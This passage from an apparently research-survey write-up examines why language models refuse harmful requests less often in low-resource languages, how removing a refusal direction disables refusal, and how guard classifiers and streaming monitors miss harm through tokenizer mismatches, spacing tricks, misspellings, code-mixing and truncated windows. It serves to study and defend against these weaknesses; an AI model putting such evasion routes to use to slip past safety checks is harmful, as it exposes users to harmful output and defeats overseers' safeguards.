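| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

Results in some languages were far from the averages. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals were unrelated to harm. In Yoruba, it refused 43.5% of harmful requests but also 39.8% of harmless ones, so the higher refusal rate was little improvement.

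GPT-4o-mini labelled the replies and was instructed to count garbled or irrelevant text as a non-refusal, so some of the 56% of requests in low-resource languages that the models didn't refuse drew useless replies rather than harmful ones. When people checked 600 of GPT-4o-mini's labels, they disagreed with 45, and in 32 of those it had recorded a refusal where they saw none. Refusal rates in these languages may therefore be even lower than the table suggests.

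Other studies find gaps of different sizes. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B complied with 7% of harmful requests in English and an average of 28% in Indian languages. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English and 35% to 55% in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. The *LSR* result is weak evidence because the study used only 14 prompts per language, the West African prompts had a historical or cultural framing that the English ones lacked, and the scoring looked for English refusal phrases, so it could miss a refusal in Yoruba.

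### When a model seems safe because it doesn't understand

A low rate of harmful answers can be just as misleading. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet et al., 2026) tested six models on 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers judged about 120 responses per model and language, recording whether each was harmful and, separately, whether it showed that the model had understood the prompt.

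Aya 101, a Cohere model that covers 101 languages including Yoruba, gave harmful answers to 60% of the English prompts and 25% of the Yoruba ones. The lower attack success rate in Yoruba doesn't show that the model is safer in that language, because it refused none of the Yoruba prompts and understood only 28% of them, compared with 68% in English. If all its harmful answers came from prompts it understood, it answered nearly nine in ten of those prompts harmfully in both languages (0.60/0.68 and 0.25/0.28). Training that improved the model's Yoruba without making it more likely to refuse would make it more dangerous.

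GPT-4o mini failed differently. Its refusal rate fell from 47% in English to 1% in Yoruba, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 18% to 41%. This is a blind spot in the full sense because the model understood 72% of the Yoruba prompts but refused almost none. Gemini 2.0 Flash shows that the failure isn't inevitable. It understood 92% of the Yoruba prompts, refused 55%, and gave harmful answers to 6%.

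The comprehension scores are imperfect. Annotators judged that GPT-4o mini understood only half the English prompts, probably because they often counted a bare refusal as showing no understanding. For Llama-3.1-8B in Yoruba, they labelled 11% of responses harmful but only 8% as showing comprehension. Even so, the low Yoruba score is relevant to Aziz and colleagues' finding that the same model refused only 20.8% of their harmful Yoruba requests. Llama may not have understood many of the requests it didn't refuse.

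### Harm recognized but not refused

To find out why refusals go missing, Aziz and colleagues looked for signs of harmfulness in the activations. They computed a harmfulness direction v in the same way as a refusal direction, from the activations at the last token of prompts in the ten high-resource languages. A prompt x with activations h(x) then has the score

s(x) = h(x) · v.

They took v from the layer where removing it reduced refusal most. In high-resource languages, removing it cut the refusal rate on harmful prompts to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so v affects refusal as well as measuring harmfulness.

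The scores also separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused.

The scores shifted downward in all three models. Suppose harmful prompts average 10 in English and harmless ones 2, and the model tends to refuse above 6. If the averages in Swahili are 5 and −1, the two groups are still easy to tell apart, but the typical harmful prompt falls below the level at which the model tends to refuse. Adding v to the activations restored refusals, and the low-resource languages needed a larger amount than the high-resource ones.

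This rules out the simplest tokenizer explanation, in which fine splitting destroys the meaning before the model can recognize harm. Fragmentation could still weaken the refusal signal, as retokenization did in English, even though much of the information about the topic survived. One might therefore expect a low but usable score if fragmentation were the cause, but one would expect the same if the model had seen few refusals in the language.

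The AUC may also overstate how well the models recognize harmful prompts. The harmful prompts came from collections of attacks and the harmless ones from a set of everyday instructions, so the direction could partly measure differences in subject and style, which translation would preserve in every language. Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifiers on harmful prompts that native speakers had translated, written or edited. The results were good for Gemma and weaker for Llama, but the harmless prompts still came from the original set.

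### Recalibrating the threshold

If the signal is present but too low, a developer can correct for the shift without retraining the model. Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction for each of ten high-resource languages and reduced these directions to a small set of coordinates. They then fitted a classifier on those coordinates and set its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language.

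The classifier runs once on each prompt, before the model replies. If it labels the prompt harmful, the method adds λv to the activations, where λ is roughly the distance between the scores of harmful and harmless prompts in high-resource languages. If it labels the prompt harmless, the method removes the activations' component along v. This avoids the main fault of constant steering, which is that the model also refuses harmless requests.

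Selectivity is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. The table gives it in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

| Model | Unmodified | High-resource examples only | With 64 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

With the target-language examples, the models refused 67.2% of harmful requests on average, up from 43.9%, and 12.7% of harmless ones, up from about 10%. Selectivity, the difference between the two refusal rates, was 54.5 points, compared with 33.6 for the best competing steering method. Accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test stayed about the same, and responses took at most 2.2% longer. Without the target-language examples, the classifier made Llama worse.

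The remaining failures had different causes in Gemma and Qwen. In Gemma, the classifier had mislabelled 94% of the harmful prompts that the model still did not refuse, so a better threshold might help. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 68% of such prompts, but the model complied or wrote something irrelevant even after the method added the direction. The worst case was Amharic, where the classifier correctly labelled 84% of harmful prompts but Qwen refused only 32%.

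The method needs access to the activations, so only someone who runs the model can use it. Aziz and colleagues present it as a complement to multilingual safety training, since it controls only when the model refuses. A separate guard classifier could fill some of the gap, but many guards don't cover these languages either.

### The case against the tokenizer

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach a bleaker conclusion about what models represent. They tested Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. They computed a refusal direction r from English prompts, without scaling it to length 1. The same calculation with prompts in another language gives a displacement q, and the share of the English signal that survives is

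retained component = (q · r) / (r · r) × 100%.

A value of 100% would mean harmful prompts in the other language move the activations along r as far as English ones do. A negative value means they move the activations the opposite way. The table gives the results at layer 16 for literal translations.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
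| Llama-3.1-8B | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Swahili in Llama is the only case above 10%. Native speakers also rewrote each harmful prompt in natural local phrasing. Oppong and colleagues define drift as the difference between the literal and local versions along r, the English refusal direction. In Hausa, the literal version activated this direction more strongly in all three models. In Amharic, the local version activated it more strongly in Qwen. The harmful displacements for the two versions pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.95 to 0.996), so language mattered far more than phrasing.

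Oppong and colleagues name fragmentation as a possible confounder, especially in Amharic. Native speakers found that the models' Amharic replies repeated the prompt, contained corrupted script or non-words, and sometimes switched to Chinese. The researchers attribute these faults to tokenization and argue that severe splitting probably distorts the activations before the stage at which the model would refuse. This mechanism is plausible because a model that receives an Amharic word as a dozen bytes has to assemble the characters before it can assemble the word. Many unrelated words also share the same byte tokens, so each token carries little information.

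However, Amharic doesn't stand out in the retained components. In Mistral, it keeps more of the signal than Swahili or Hausa, which both use Latin script. If fragmentation were the main reason for the loss, Amharic should lose the most signal in every model.

The results also conflict with those of Aziz and colleagues. A negative value for Amharic in Llama means that harmful prompts score lower than safe ones along the English direction, whereas Aziz and colleagues could separate the two in the same model. The data may explain the difference. Aziz and colleagues translated the same prompts into every language, so differences in topic and style carried over and could help the direction transfer. Oppong and colleagues took their safe and harmful prompts in the African languages from unrelated datasets, and the English pair from another, so differences unrelated to harm could hide a real signal.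 They also read a later layer of Llama, and describe their evidence as correlational.

### Comparing refusal with fragmentation

If fragmentation drives the gap, refusal rates should fall as tokens per word rise. Three low-resource languages have both token counts in *The African Language Tax* and refusal rates from Aziz and colleagues. Both studies use the same Llama tokenizer, but the token counts for Qwen come from a later version than the refusal rates do.

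| Language | Script | Tokens per word, Llama | Harmful refused, Llama | Tokens per word, Qwen | Harmful refused, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Latin | 2.5 | 38.6% | 2.5 | 22.9% |
| Yoruba | Latin | 2.9 | 20.8% | 2.9 | 43.5% |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 11.9 | 9.8% | 6.5 | 4.4% |

Amharic has both the most tokens per word and the fewest refusals in each model, as the tokenizer explanation predicts. The rest of the table fits that explanation poorly. Llama refused 92.7% of the harmful requests in English and 9.8% in Amharic, but more than half of that drop also appears in Swahili, which has only 2.5 tokens per word. Qwen's tokenizer produces about half as many tokens per Amharic word as Llama's, yet Qwen refused less often.

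Polish makes a better comparison for Swahili. *Tokka-Bench* gives a range of 2.2 to 3.7 tokens per word for Polish and Czech, so tokenizers split Polish about as finely as Swahili. But Llama refused 80.6% of harmful requests in Polish, and Qwen refused 87.6%. Polish has a much larger share of the web than Swahili does.

Models can also use a similar number of tokens per word in a language and still refuse harmful requests at very different rates. On Swahili Wikipedia, *FineWeb2* (2025) reports 2.2 tokens per word for Qwen2.5 and 1.8 for Gemma. Qwen refused 22.9% of harmful Swahili requests and Gemma 86.2%. The small difference in tokens per word can't plausibly explain such a large gap in refusals.

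These comparisons cover only a few languages and combine studies that counted tokens in different texts. They still suggest that moderate fragmentation, of two or three tokens per word, explains little of the gap. They don't show whether splitting words almost into single bytes adds a further loss in languages such as Amharic. A language with little web text would have both few merges in the tokenizer and little training data for the model, so the two causes usually occur together.

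### The case for scarce safety data

Developers train models to refuse using examples mostly in English and a few other large languages. A model may therefore learn enough Swahili from ordinary text to follow a harmful request, but see too few examples of refusing one in Swahili. Wei and colleagues proposed the same explanation, which they call mismatched generalization, for requests encoded in Base64.

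In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal components that lead models to refuse requests in languages other than English. They identified neurons that contribute to refusals, traced connections between them across layers, and kept the connections that each language shared with English. Disabling these shared connections raised the average attack success rate from 31.4% to 52.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 32.5% to 91.7% in Qwen3-8B. Disabling an equal number of random connections had almost no effect. Refusal in the other languages therefore seems to depend heavily on connections that are also involved in refusal in English.

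They then fine-tuned less than 1% of the parameters to strengthen these connections. On a benchmark of English requests translated by native speakers, Gemma-2-9B's attack success rate fell from 20.3% to 4.1% in Bengali and from 14.6% to 2.9% in Swahili. The tokenizer stayed the same, so splitting Bengali into many small tokens didn't prevent the repair. But this doesn't prove that the training data caused the fault, because extra safety training could also compensate for a signal weakened by fragmentation.

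Kompella and Mahajan provide evidence about where the failure occurs in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. Every layer after the first contains many small expert networks and sends each token to only a few of them. In the middle of the model, the harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90. Near the output, where the model turns its decision into a refusal, the experts most associated with harmful prompts were almost entirely different across languages. Their overlap fell from 0.43 at layer 11 to 0.03 at layer 18, on a scale where 1 means identical sets.

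Missing safety training explains a failure at that late stage more easily than an inability to read the tokens does. Adding the harmfulness direction at every step of the reply restored refusal for 65% of the harmful requests that the model had answered, while making it refuse only 4% of harmless ones. Still, the harmfulness signal was about 50% stronger in English than in any Indian language, so the languages already differed before the late layers. Fragmentation and the amount of ordinary training text could both contribute to that difference.

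Tokenizers fragment Nigerian Pidgin less because it uses Latin script and takes much of its vocabulary from English, so a model doesn't have to assemble it from bytes. In the study by Anyanwu and colleagues, the rate of harmful answers still rose in four of the six models.

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Pidgin | Refused, English | Refused, Pidgin | Understood, Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
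| Qwen3-32B | 13% | 28% | 34% | 27% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16% | 31% | 38% | 36% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 46% | 21% | 8% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 23% | 47% | 37% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 12% | 69% | 67% | 98% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 48% | 5% | 4% | 52% |

With about 120 responses in each group, chance is unlikely to explain the increases for Qwen and Llama-3.3-70B, but it could explain GPT-4o mini's. Qwen is the clearest case, because it interpreted nearly all the Pidgin prompts correctly and gave harmful answers about twice as often as in English. A safety gap can therefore arise without an unfamiliar script or byte-level splitting.

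The Pidgin results don't fully rule out the tokenizer as a cause. Anyanwu and colleagues didn't count tokens, and Pidgin spells some English words by sound, which can break up familiar tokens as a misspelling does. Llama-3.3-70B also refused almost as often in Pidgin as in English, so most of its increase in harmfulness came from more harmful content in the replies it did give. Different native speakers judged each language and may have applied different standards for harm.

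None of these studies changed the tokenizer while keeping the safety data fixed. A developer could do this by training two copies of a model on the same ordinary Amharic text, one with added Amharic tokens and one with the old vocabulary, and giving neither any Amharic safety examples. If the copy with added tokens refused more harmful requests and both copies understood the requests equally well, fragmentation would account for the difference. Retokenized English can't replace this test because its small pieces are unfamiliar to the model, whereas a model has learned all its Amharic from such pieces.

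## Guard classifiers whose tokenizer differs from the policy model's

A policy model may answer a harmful request because it is spelled oddly, or because it is in Swahili and the model was trained on few Swahili refusals. A guard classifier can block such requests, but it has its own tokenizer and its own gaps. A harmful answer reaches the user when the policy model complies and the guard misses it, so the guard offers less protection the more often both models fail on the same inputs.

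### Encoding one text twice

Suppose a service uses a guard model to check both requests and answers. The guard's tokenizer encodes the user's message together with the guard's instructions. If the guard labels the message safe, the policy's tokenizer encodes the message from its original characters. The service then decodes the policy's answer to text, and the guard's tokenizer encodes that text for a second check, so no token IDs pass between the two models.

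Suppose the policy's tokenizer has learned the merges "ug", "un" and "hug", while the guard's tokenizer, built on a different corpus, has learned "un", "bun" and "pun". The policy receives "hug" as one token and "bun" as [b, un]. The guard receives "bun" as one token and "hug" as [h, u, g]. Each model has a familiar token for one word and must recognize the other from pieces that carry little information about it. Misspellings also affect the models differently: the policy receives "huggs" as [hug, g, s], but the guard receives five single letters. The misspelling "bunn" keeps the token "bun" only for the guard.

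A split word doesn't always cause an error, because models can often recognize a word from its pieces. But guards are often much smaller than the models they protect, and in Zheng and colleagues' tests, the weaker models handled unusual tokens worst.

A guard catches more of the policy model's failures when the two models fail on different inputs. Suppose the policy answers 10% of harmful requests and the guard misses 10%. If their errors are independent, 1% of the requests get past both, but if they fail on exactly the same requests, 10% get past and the guard adds nothing. A guard built from the same model family as the policy may be closer to the second case. Alibaba's Qwen Team fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-Gen from the Qwen3 chat models (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). Used with a Qwen3 policy, this guard would split the user's words in the same places as the policy, so a spelling that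 breaks up a sensitive word would break it up for both models.

Guards respond differently to the same change in the text. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) added extra spaces to harmful prompts, and the guards they tested rated the altered prompts as less harmful. Qwen3Guard-Gen's scores fell steadily as the changes grew, while those of Meta's Llama Guard 3 fell and then partly recovered. Tasawong and colleagues think the tokenizer probably explains the recovery, but they didn't test this. Their own guards kept high scores even though two of the three build on Qwen models, as Qwen3Guard-Gen does, so training can probably offset much of the effect.

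### From 20 tokens to 35

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, measured how much the number of tokens changes between two guards. One was DeBERTa, a small model that Leong had fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe, and the other was Llama Guard 3. If τ_D and τ_L are their encoders and |τ(x)| is the number of tokens in an encoded text, the ratio is

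r = |τ_L(x)| / |τ_D(x)|.

For 100 random sequences of DeBERTa tokens, r averaged 1.729, so a sequence of 20 tokens became about 35 under Llama Guard's tokenizer.

This figure is for random sequences of DeBERTa tokens, which are mostly gibberish made of pieces that fit DeBERTa's vocabulary by construction and no other vocabulary especially well. The ratio for normal English is probably much closer to 1, because both tokenizers have single tokens for many common English words.

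Leong offers the ratio as a possible reason why failures don't carry over between guard families, but didn't test this explanation. In one test, none of 50 inputs altered to make DeBERTa label them safe also changed Llama Guard's verdict. With only 50 inputs, the true rate of carryover could still be as high as 7%. Replacing one DeBERTa token can move several token boundaries for Llama Guard, so a change that makes DeBERTa misclassify an input may have an unrelated effect on Llama Guard.

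Leong's results also show that guards can disagree without having different tokenizers. Text-Moderation, a guard built on the same version of DeBERTa, should split text the same way. Yet on inputs altered to fool DeBERTa, its scores differed from DeBERTa's by an average of 0.899 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.784 for Llama Guard. Different training was apparently enough to cause the disagreement. Isolating the tokenizer's effect would require training otherwise identical guards with different tokenizers, as Altıntaş and colleagues did with general language models.

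### Disagreement as a warning

If two guards rarely fail on the same input, a large difference between their scores suggests that one of them has failed. Let f_A(x) be the first guard's estimate of the probability that text x is unsafe, and f_B(x) the second's. Their disagreement is

d(x) = |f_B(x) − f_A(x)|.

If DeBERTa gives a request a score of 0.02 and Llama Guard gives it 0.90, the difference d is 0.88. Leong set the alarm threshold so that 5% of unaltered inputs would exceed it, then applied it to 49 altered inputs that DeBERTa had scored as safe. Comparison with Llama Guard flagged 37 of them (75.5%), and comparison with Text-Moderation flagged 46 (93.9%). Adding random text of the same length to the same prompts set off the Llama Guard alarm only 12.2% of the time, so the alarm was responding to more than odd-looking text.

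Using both comparisons flagged 48 of the 49, but each extra guard also adds false alarms. If each comparison wrongly flags 5% of inputs and the errors are independent, the two together will wrongly flag 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%. Leong didn't adjust the thresholds to keep the combined rate constant, so part of the improvement may come from accepting more false alarms.

A general language model can serve as the second guard. Leong asked such models to rate the same 49 inputs and counted a rating of at least 0.5 as a detection. Detection rates ranged from 49% to 96% across 19 models. GPT-4o mini caught 83.7% and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts. Most models gave nearly the same average ratings with and without the added text, so they were apparently recognizing the harmful request rather than the alteration.

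When two guards disagree, at least one is wrong, but they can also agree and both be wrong. The comparison flagged only 1 of 50 harmful inputs that both models rated as harmful, which doesn't matter because the first guard would block them anyway. The danger is that both guards miss the harm. Leong simulated an attacker with access to the weights of two versions of DeBERTa. After the attack, both versions scored 6 of 13 prompts as safe that they had both originally labelled unsafe. These guards shared a tokenizer, and Leong didn't run the same test on guards with different tokenizers.

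Two guards can also miss the same text without a deliberate attack. If neither has learned to recognize harmful Amharic, both may give it a low score, and comparing their scores will not flag it. If only one handles Amharic badly, the two may often disagree on harmless messages, so a threshold set on English may not suit other languages. Leong saw a similar problem with a monitor that tracks changes in one guard's scores over time. When harmless traffic became more varied, the monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, and recalibrating it on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

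### How much text fits in a guard's window

A guard can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its window. The window must hold the guard's instructions as well as the text, and often the earlier conversation too. If W is the window, c the number of tokens those extras take up, and F the fragmentation rate of the language, the number of words the guard can check is

n = (W − c) / F.

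Llama Guard 3 builds on Llama 3.1, which has a context window of about 128,000 tokens. The values in the table are calculated, not measured, by dividing that window and a short one of 512 tokens by Llama 3.1's tokens per word in four languages, with c set to zero.

| Language | Tokens per word | Words in 128,000 tokens | Words in 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 2.5 | 51,200 | 205 |
| Yoruba | 2.9 | 44,100 | 177 |
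| Amharic | 11.9 | 10,800 | 43 |
| Odia | 16.8 | 7,600 | 30 |

Few messages in any of these languages would fill the full window. The last column matters when an operator cuts text into short pieces to save time or money, or when the guard has a short window. XLM-R, the multilingual model behind the guard in *CREST* (2025), accepts only 512 tokens, though its tokenizer splits these languages differently from Llama's.

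If a service gives Llama Guard only the first 512 tokens of an Amharic message, the guard would check about 43 words, while the policy model might process the whole message. Checking the message in successive pieces avoids this gap, but it requires more guard runs and gives each run less context.

Comparing translations of the same text is fairer than comparing word counts. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, OpenAI's greeting took 24 tokens in English and 45 in Telugu. At that rate, a full window would hold about 53% as much content in Telugu as in English (24/45).

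Because of an error in Leong's experiment, the test code kept only the first 1,000 characters of each input. In 200 of 300 long inputs, the harmful passage came after that point, so the guards scored only harmless text. A token limit would have the same effect, but it would cut the text off sooner in a language that the tokenizer splits into smaller pieces.

### Languages listed and languages tested

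The Qwen Team says Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but Chinese makes up 26.6% of its 1.19 million training examples, English 21.9%, and eleven other languages most of the rest. The remaining 106 languages share 5.6%, or about 67,000 examples, an average of about 630 each. The team translated its data into only 15 additional languages, so many of the 106 probably had no safety examples. In those languages, the guard has to rely on what the underlying Qwen3 model learned from ordinary text.

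The tests also cover fewer languages than the list. The multilingual benchmarks RTP-LX and PolyGuard have results for 40 and 17 languages, respectively. They share at least nine, so at least 71 of the 119 languages have no score on either.

Guard studies usually report F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) with recall R (the share of harmful texts that the guard flags):

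F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The table shows F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for prompts in RTP-LX. Qwen3Guard-Gen can label a text "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. PolyGuard-Qwen is a guard trained for 17 languages by the developers of the PolyGuard benchmark.

| Guard | English | Chinese | Arabic | Indonesian | 30 other languages, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
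| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 92.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 75.3 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, loose | 74.8 | 62.4 | 43.5 | 54.9 | 43.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 91.2 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 74.6 | 78.6 |
| WildGuard-7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 17.3 | 41.5 | 37.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 50.7 | 46.0 |

WildGuard has the highest English score, but its score drops sharply in Arabic, so an English test would be a poor guide to choosing a multilingual guard. Llama Guard's scores are low and nearly the same in every column.

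Switching Qwen3Guard-Gen from strict to loose mode lowers its score by 17 points in English and by 40 points in the 30 other languages. The guard apparently labels many harmful prompts in those languages as controversial instead of unsafe. Aziz and colleagues found a similar downward shift inside policy models.

### What the averages hide

The average for 30 languages could include some very low scores. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports separate results for all 17 PolyGuard languages. Its multilingual guard, a 0.8-billion-parameter model that checks responses, had an average F1 of 83.1, compared with 78.1 for the best Qwen3Guard-Gen model.

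| Language | F1 | Harmful responses missed | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.1 | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 83.1 | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| Arabic | 82.7 | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| Thai | 73.9 | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Hindi | 64.2 | 22.2% | 12.8% |

HaloGuard missed harmful responses nearly five times as often in Hindi as in English, although its training data included Hindi. It scored 64.2 in Hindi, but its average over Hindi, Thai and six European languages was 81.1. The Qwen Team's results for the same benchmark combine these eight languages. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B averaged about 77, slightly below its English score of 78 to 79, but that average doesn't show how well it handles Hindi.

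PolyGuard covers 17 languages, but none of the six low-resource languages in Aziz and colleagues' refusal tests, such as Swahili and Amharic. More recent work has similar gaps. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided translation errors in *BabelSafe* by writing test data directly in each language from local regulations, but none of their 13 language settings is low-resource. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, tested their guard on PolyGuard and on 28 languages from RTP-LX. *CREST* aims to cover 100 languages but uses training data in only 13, all high-resource, and relies on similarities between languages to cover the rest.

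*UbuntuGuard* (2026), which covers African languages, reports that every family of guards scored highest on its English baseline, where one model reached 98.56. It warns that high English scores overstate how well guards work in low-resource languages.

Mixed-language text is another gap. Every HaloGuard training example is in a single language, and Lenin and colleagues acknowledge that this only partly prepares the guard for mixed input. This could be a serious weakness, since OpenAI's moderation service flagged only 7% of Aswal and Jaiswal's harmful prompts, which mixed Hindi and English and respelled words.

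### Local knowledge and changes of verdict

Southeast Asian languages have better tests. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) covers seven of them, including Burmese, and pairs each item with an English version. Native speakers wrote or checked every item. Tasawong and colleagues used it to compare general safety prompts with prompts for content that depends on local culture.

| Guard | General, English | General, regional languages | Cultural, English | Cultural, regional languages |
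|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 94.8 | 91.0 | 54.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 90.4 | 55.4 | 44.1 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral 8B | 93.8 | 88.3 | 49.9 | 41.1 |
| SEA-Guard-12B | 95.9 | 93.6 | 59.7 | 61.7 |

On general prompts, changing the language lowered the first three guards' scores by only 3.5 to 5.5 points. Their scores on cultural prompts were much lower even in English, so most of the difference between general and cultural prompts can't come from how a tokenizer splits Burmese or Thai. A guard that lacks the cultural knowledge needed to recognize a statement as offensive in Indonesia will miss it in any language.

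These scores measure the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how well a guard ranks harmful texts above harmless ones across all thresholds. A guard that ranks Burmese prompts correctly can therefore do well on this measure even if it scores them all too low for its fixed threshold. The measure also depends on the share of harmful items, which may differ between the general and cultural sets. Tasawong and colleagues left out Khmer and Lao because they had no benchmarks for those languages.

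Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, directly measured how often translating a request changes a guard's verdict. The guards they tested decide whether an AI agent may take its next action, such as sending an email. They translated only the user's request, leaving the agent's earlier steps and the proposed action unchanged. They also changed a few spaces in the English requests to see how often verdicts changed for no good reason. After subtracting that rate, they found that translation changed an average of 1.5% of verdicts in French, 3.1% in Turkish, 4.2% in Swahili and 4.4% in Amharic among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters.

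The guards changed their verdicts almost equally often in Amharic and Swahili. If fine splitting caused these changes, they should have been much more common in Amharic. The amount of training data better matches how the languages rank, but five languages are too few to separate the causes.

The average also combines different kinds of error. With Amharic requests, the share of unsafe actions caught by Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B fell by 7.4 percentage points, while the share of safe actions wrongly blocked by the larger Nemotron 3.5 30B rose by 5.0 points. The strongest commercial guards changed by about one point at most. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts even when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request, so its consistency doesn't show that it understood the translations.

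The extra verdict changes occurred mainly where the agent's own notes repeated the request in English. The mismatch between a foreign-language request and English notes may have affected the smaller guards' verdicts. If so, even a guard that processed the request without error could change its verdict.

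## Monitoring output token by token and from stored transcripts

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still generating it. A guard that checks only complete texts must either hold the answer back or let the user read part of it unchecked. A streaming monitor scores the answer after each token, so it can stop a harmful one partway through. Other monitors work later, from saved transcripts. Both kinds often have to re-encode the model's output, and the resulting tokens may not match the ones the model generated.

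### How Qwen3Guard-Stream scores a token

The Qwen Team released a streaming version of its guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream, alongside the version that judges whole texts. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, it adds small classifiers to the final layer of a Qwen3 model. If h is the guard's activation vector after the newest token, the risk classifier computes

x = LayerNorm(W₁h)

y = softmax(W₂x).

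W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, LayerNorm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into probabilities for three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. A second classifier identifies the type of harm. The guard stores its earlier calculations, so each new token requires only one more step. The version for whole texts would have to reprocess the entire answer at every check.

To train the classifiers, the team needed a label for every token, but safety datasets label whole answers. The team therefore searched each harmful answer for the token where the harm begins. They cut the answer after each token, had several language models complete it, and classified the completed answers with the whole-text guard. They chose the first token for which at least 85% of the completed answers were unsafe or controversial and a larger model also classified the text up to the cut as unsafe by itself.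 That token and every later one received the answer's label, and all earlier tokens were labeled safe.

The streaming guard scores about two F1 points lower than the whole-text guard on average. The gap is larger for small models outside English. On PolyGuard's responses in loose mode, the smallest streaming guard (0.6 billion parameters) scored 76.2 in English, slightly above the whole-text guard of the same size. On the group of eight languages that includes Hindi and Thai, it scored 67.3, while the whole-text guard scored 73.3.

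The team also tested how early the guard flags harm. Human annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 harmful answers, and the guard's first flag fell within that sentence in about 86% of them. Detection was harder when the output included the model's reasoning before its answer. The guard detected the harm within 128 tokens in 66.8% of 569 such cases.

### When the policy uses another tokenizer

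Qwen3Guard-Stream takes token IDs as input, not text. In its published instructions, Qwen recommends the guard for monitoring models that share Qwen3's tokenizer. With any other model, the operator has to re-encode the output in Qwen3's vocabulary and feed it to the guard step by step. This applies even to some of Alibaba's own models, because Qwen3 has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and Qwen3.8 has about 248,000.

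Re-encoding a finished answer is simple, but an unfinished one is harder because the newest token can change how the earlier text is split. Suppose the policy generates "hugs" one letter at a time, and the guard's tokenizer has the merges "ug" and "hug". After two letters, the guard's tokenizer splits the text into "h" and "u". When the "g" arrives, it encodes all three letters as the single token "hug", replacing the two earlier tokens.

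| Text so far | Guard's encoding | Effect on tokens already scored |
|---|---|---|
| h | [h] | – |
| hu | [h, u] | None |
| hug | [hug] | Replaces both |
| hugs | [hug, s] | None |

By the third step, the guard has already scored "h" and "u", which are no longer part of the canonical encoding. The operator can leave them in place and add "g", but then the guard processes the non-canonical sequence [h, u, g]. The operator can also discard the guard's calculations for the two letters and process "hug" instead, but this takes extra time and withdraws scores that the system may already have acted on. Or the operator can wait until the word is complete. BPE doesn't merge across spaces, so the split is normally final once the next word begins. The delay is short in English, but it could be long in Chinese, Thai and Burmese, which don't put spaces between words.

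Sometimes the policy's newest token doesn't correspond to any text. The Telugu word పేరు ("name") consists of four characters of three bytes each. If the policy writes it in single bytes, the output decodes cleanly only after the third, sixth, ninth and twelfth tokens. After each of the other eight, the last character is incomplete, and many decoders insert a replacement character, a symbol that stands for unreadable bytes. A guard that receives this symbol is scoring text that the policy never wrote, and the symbol disappears once the missing bytes arrive. A system can avoid this by holding back incomplete bytes, but then the guard can't score every token.

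### Forecasting harm from text

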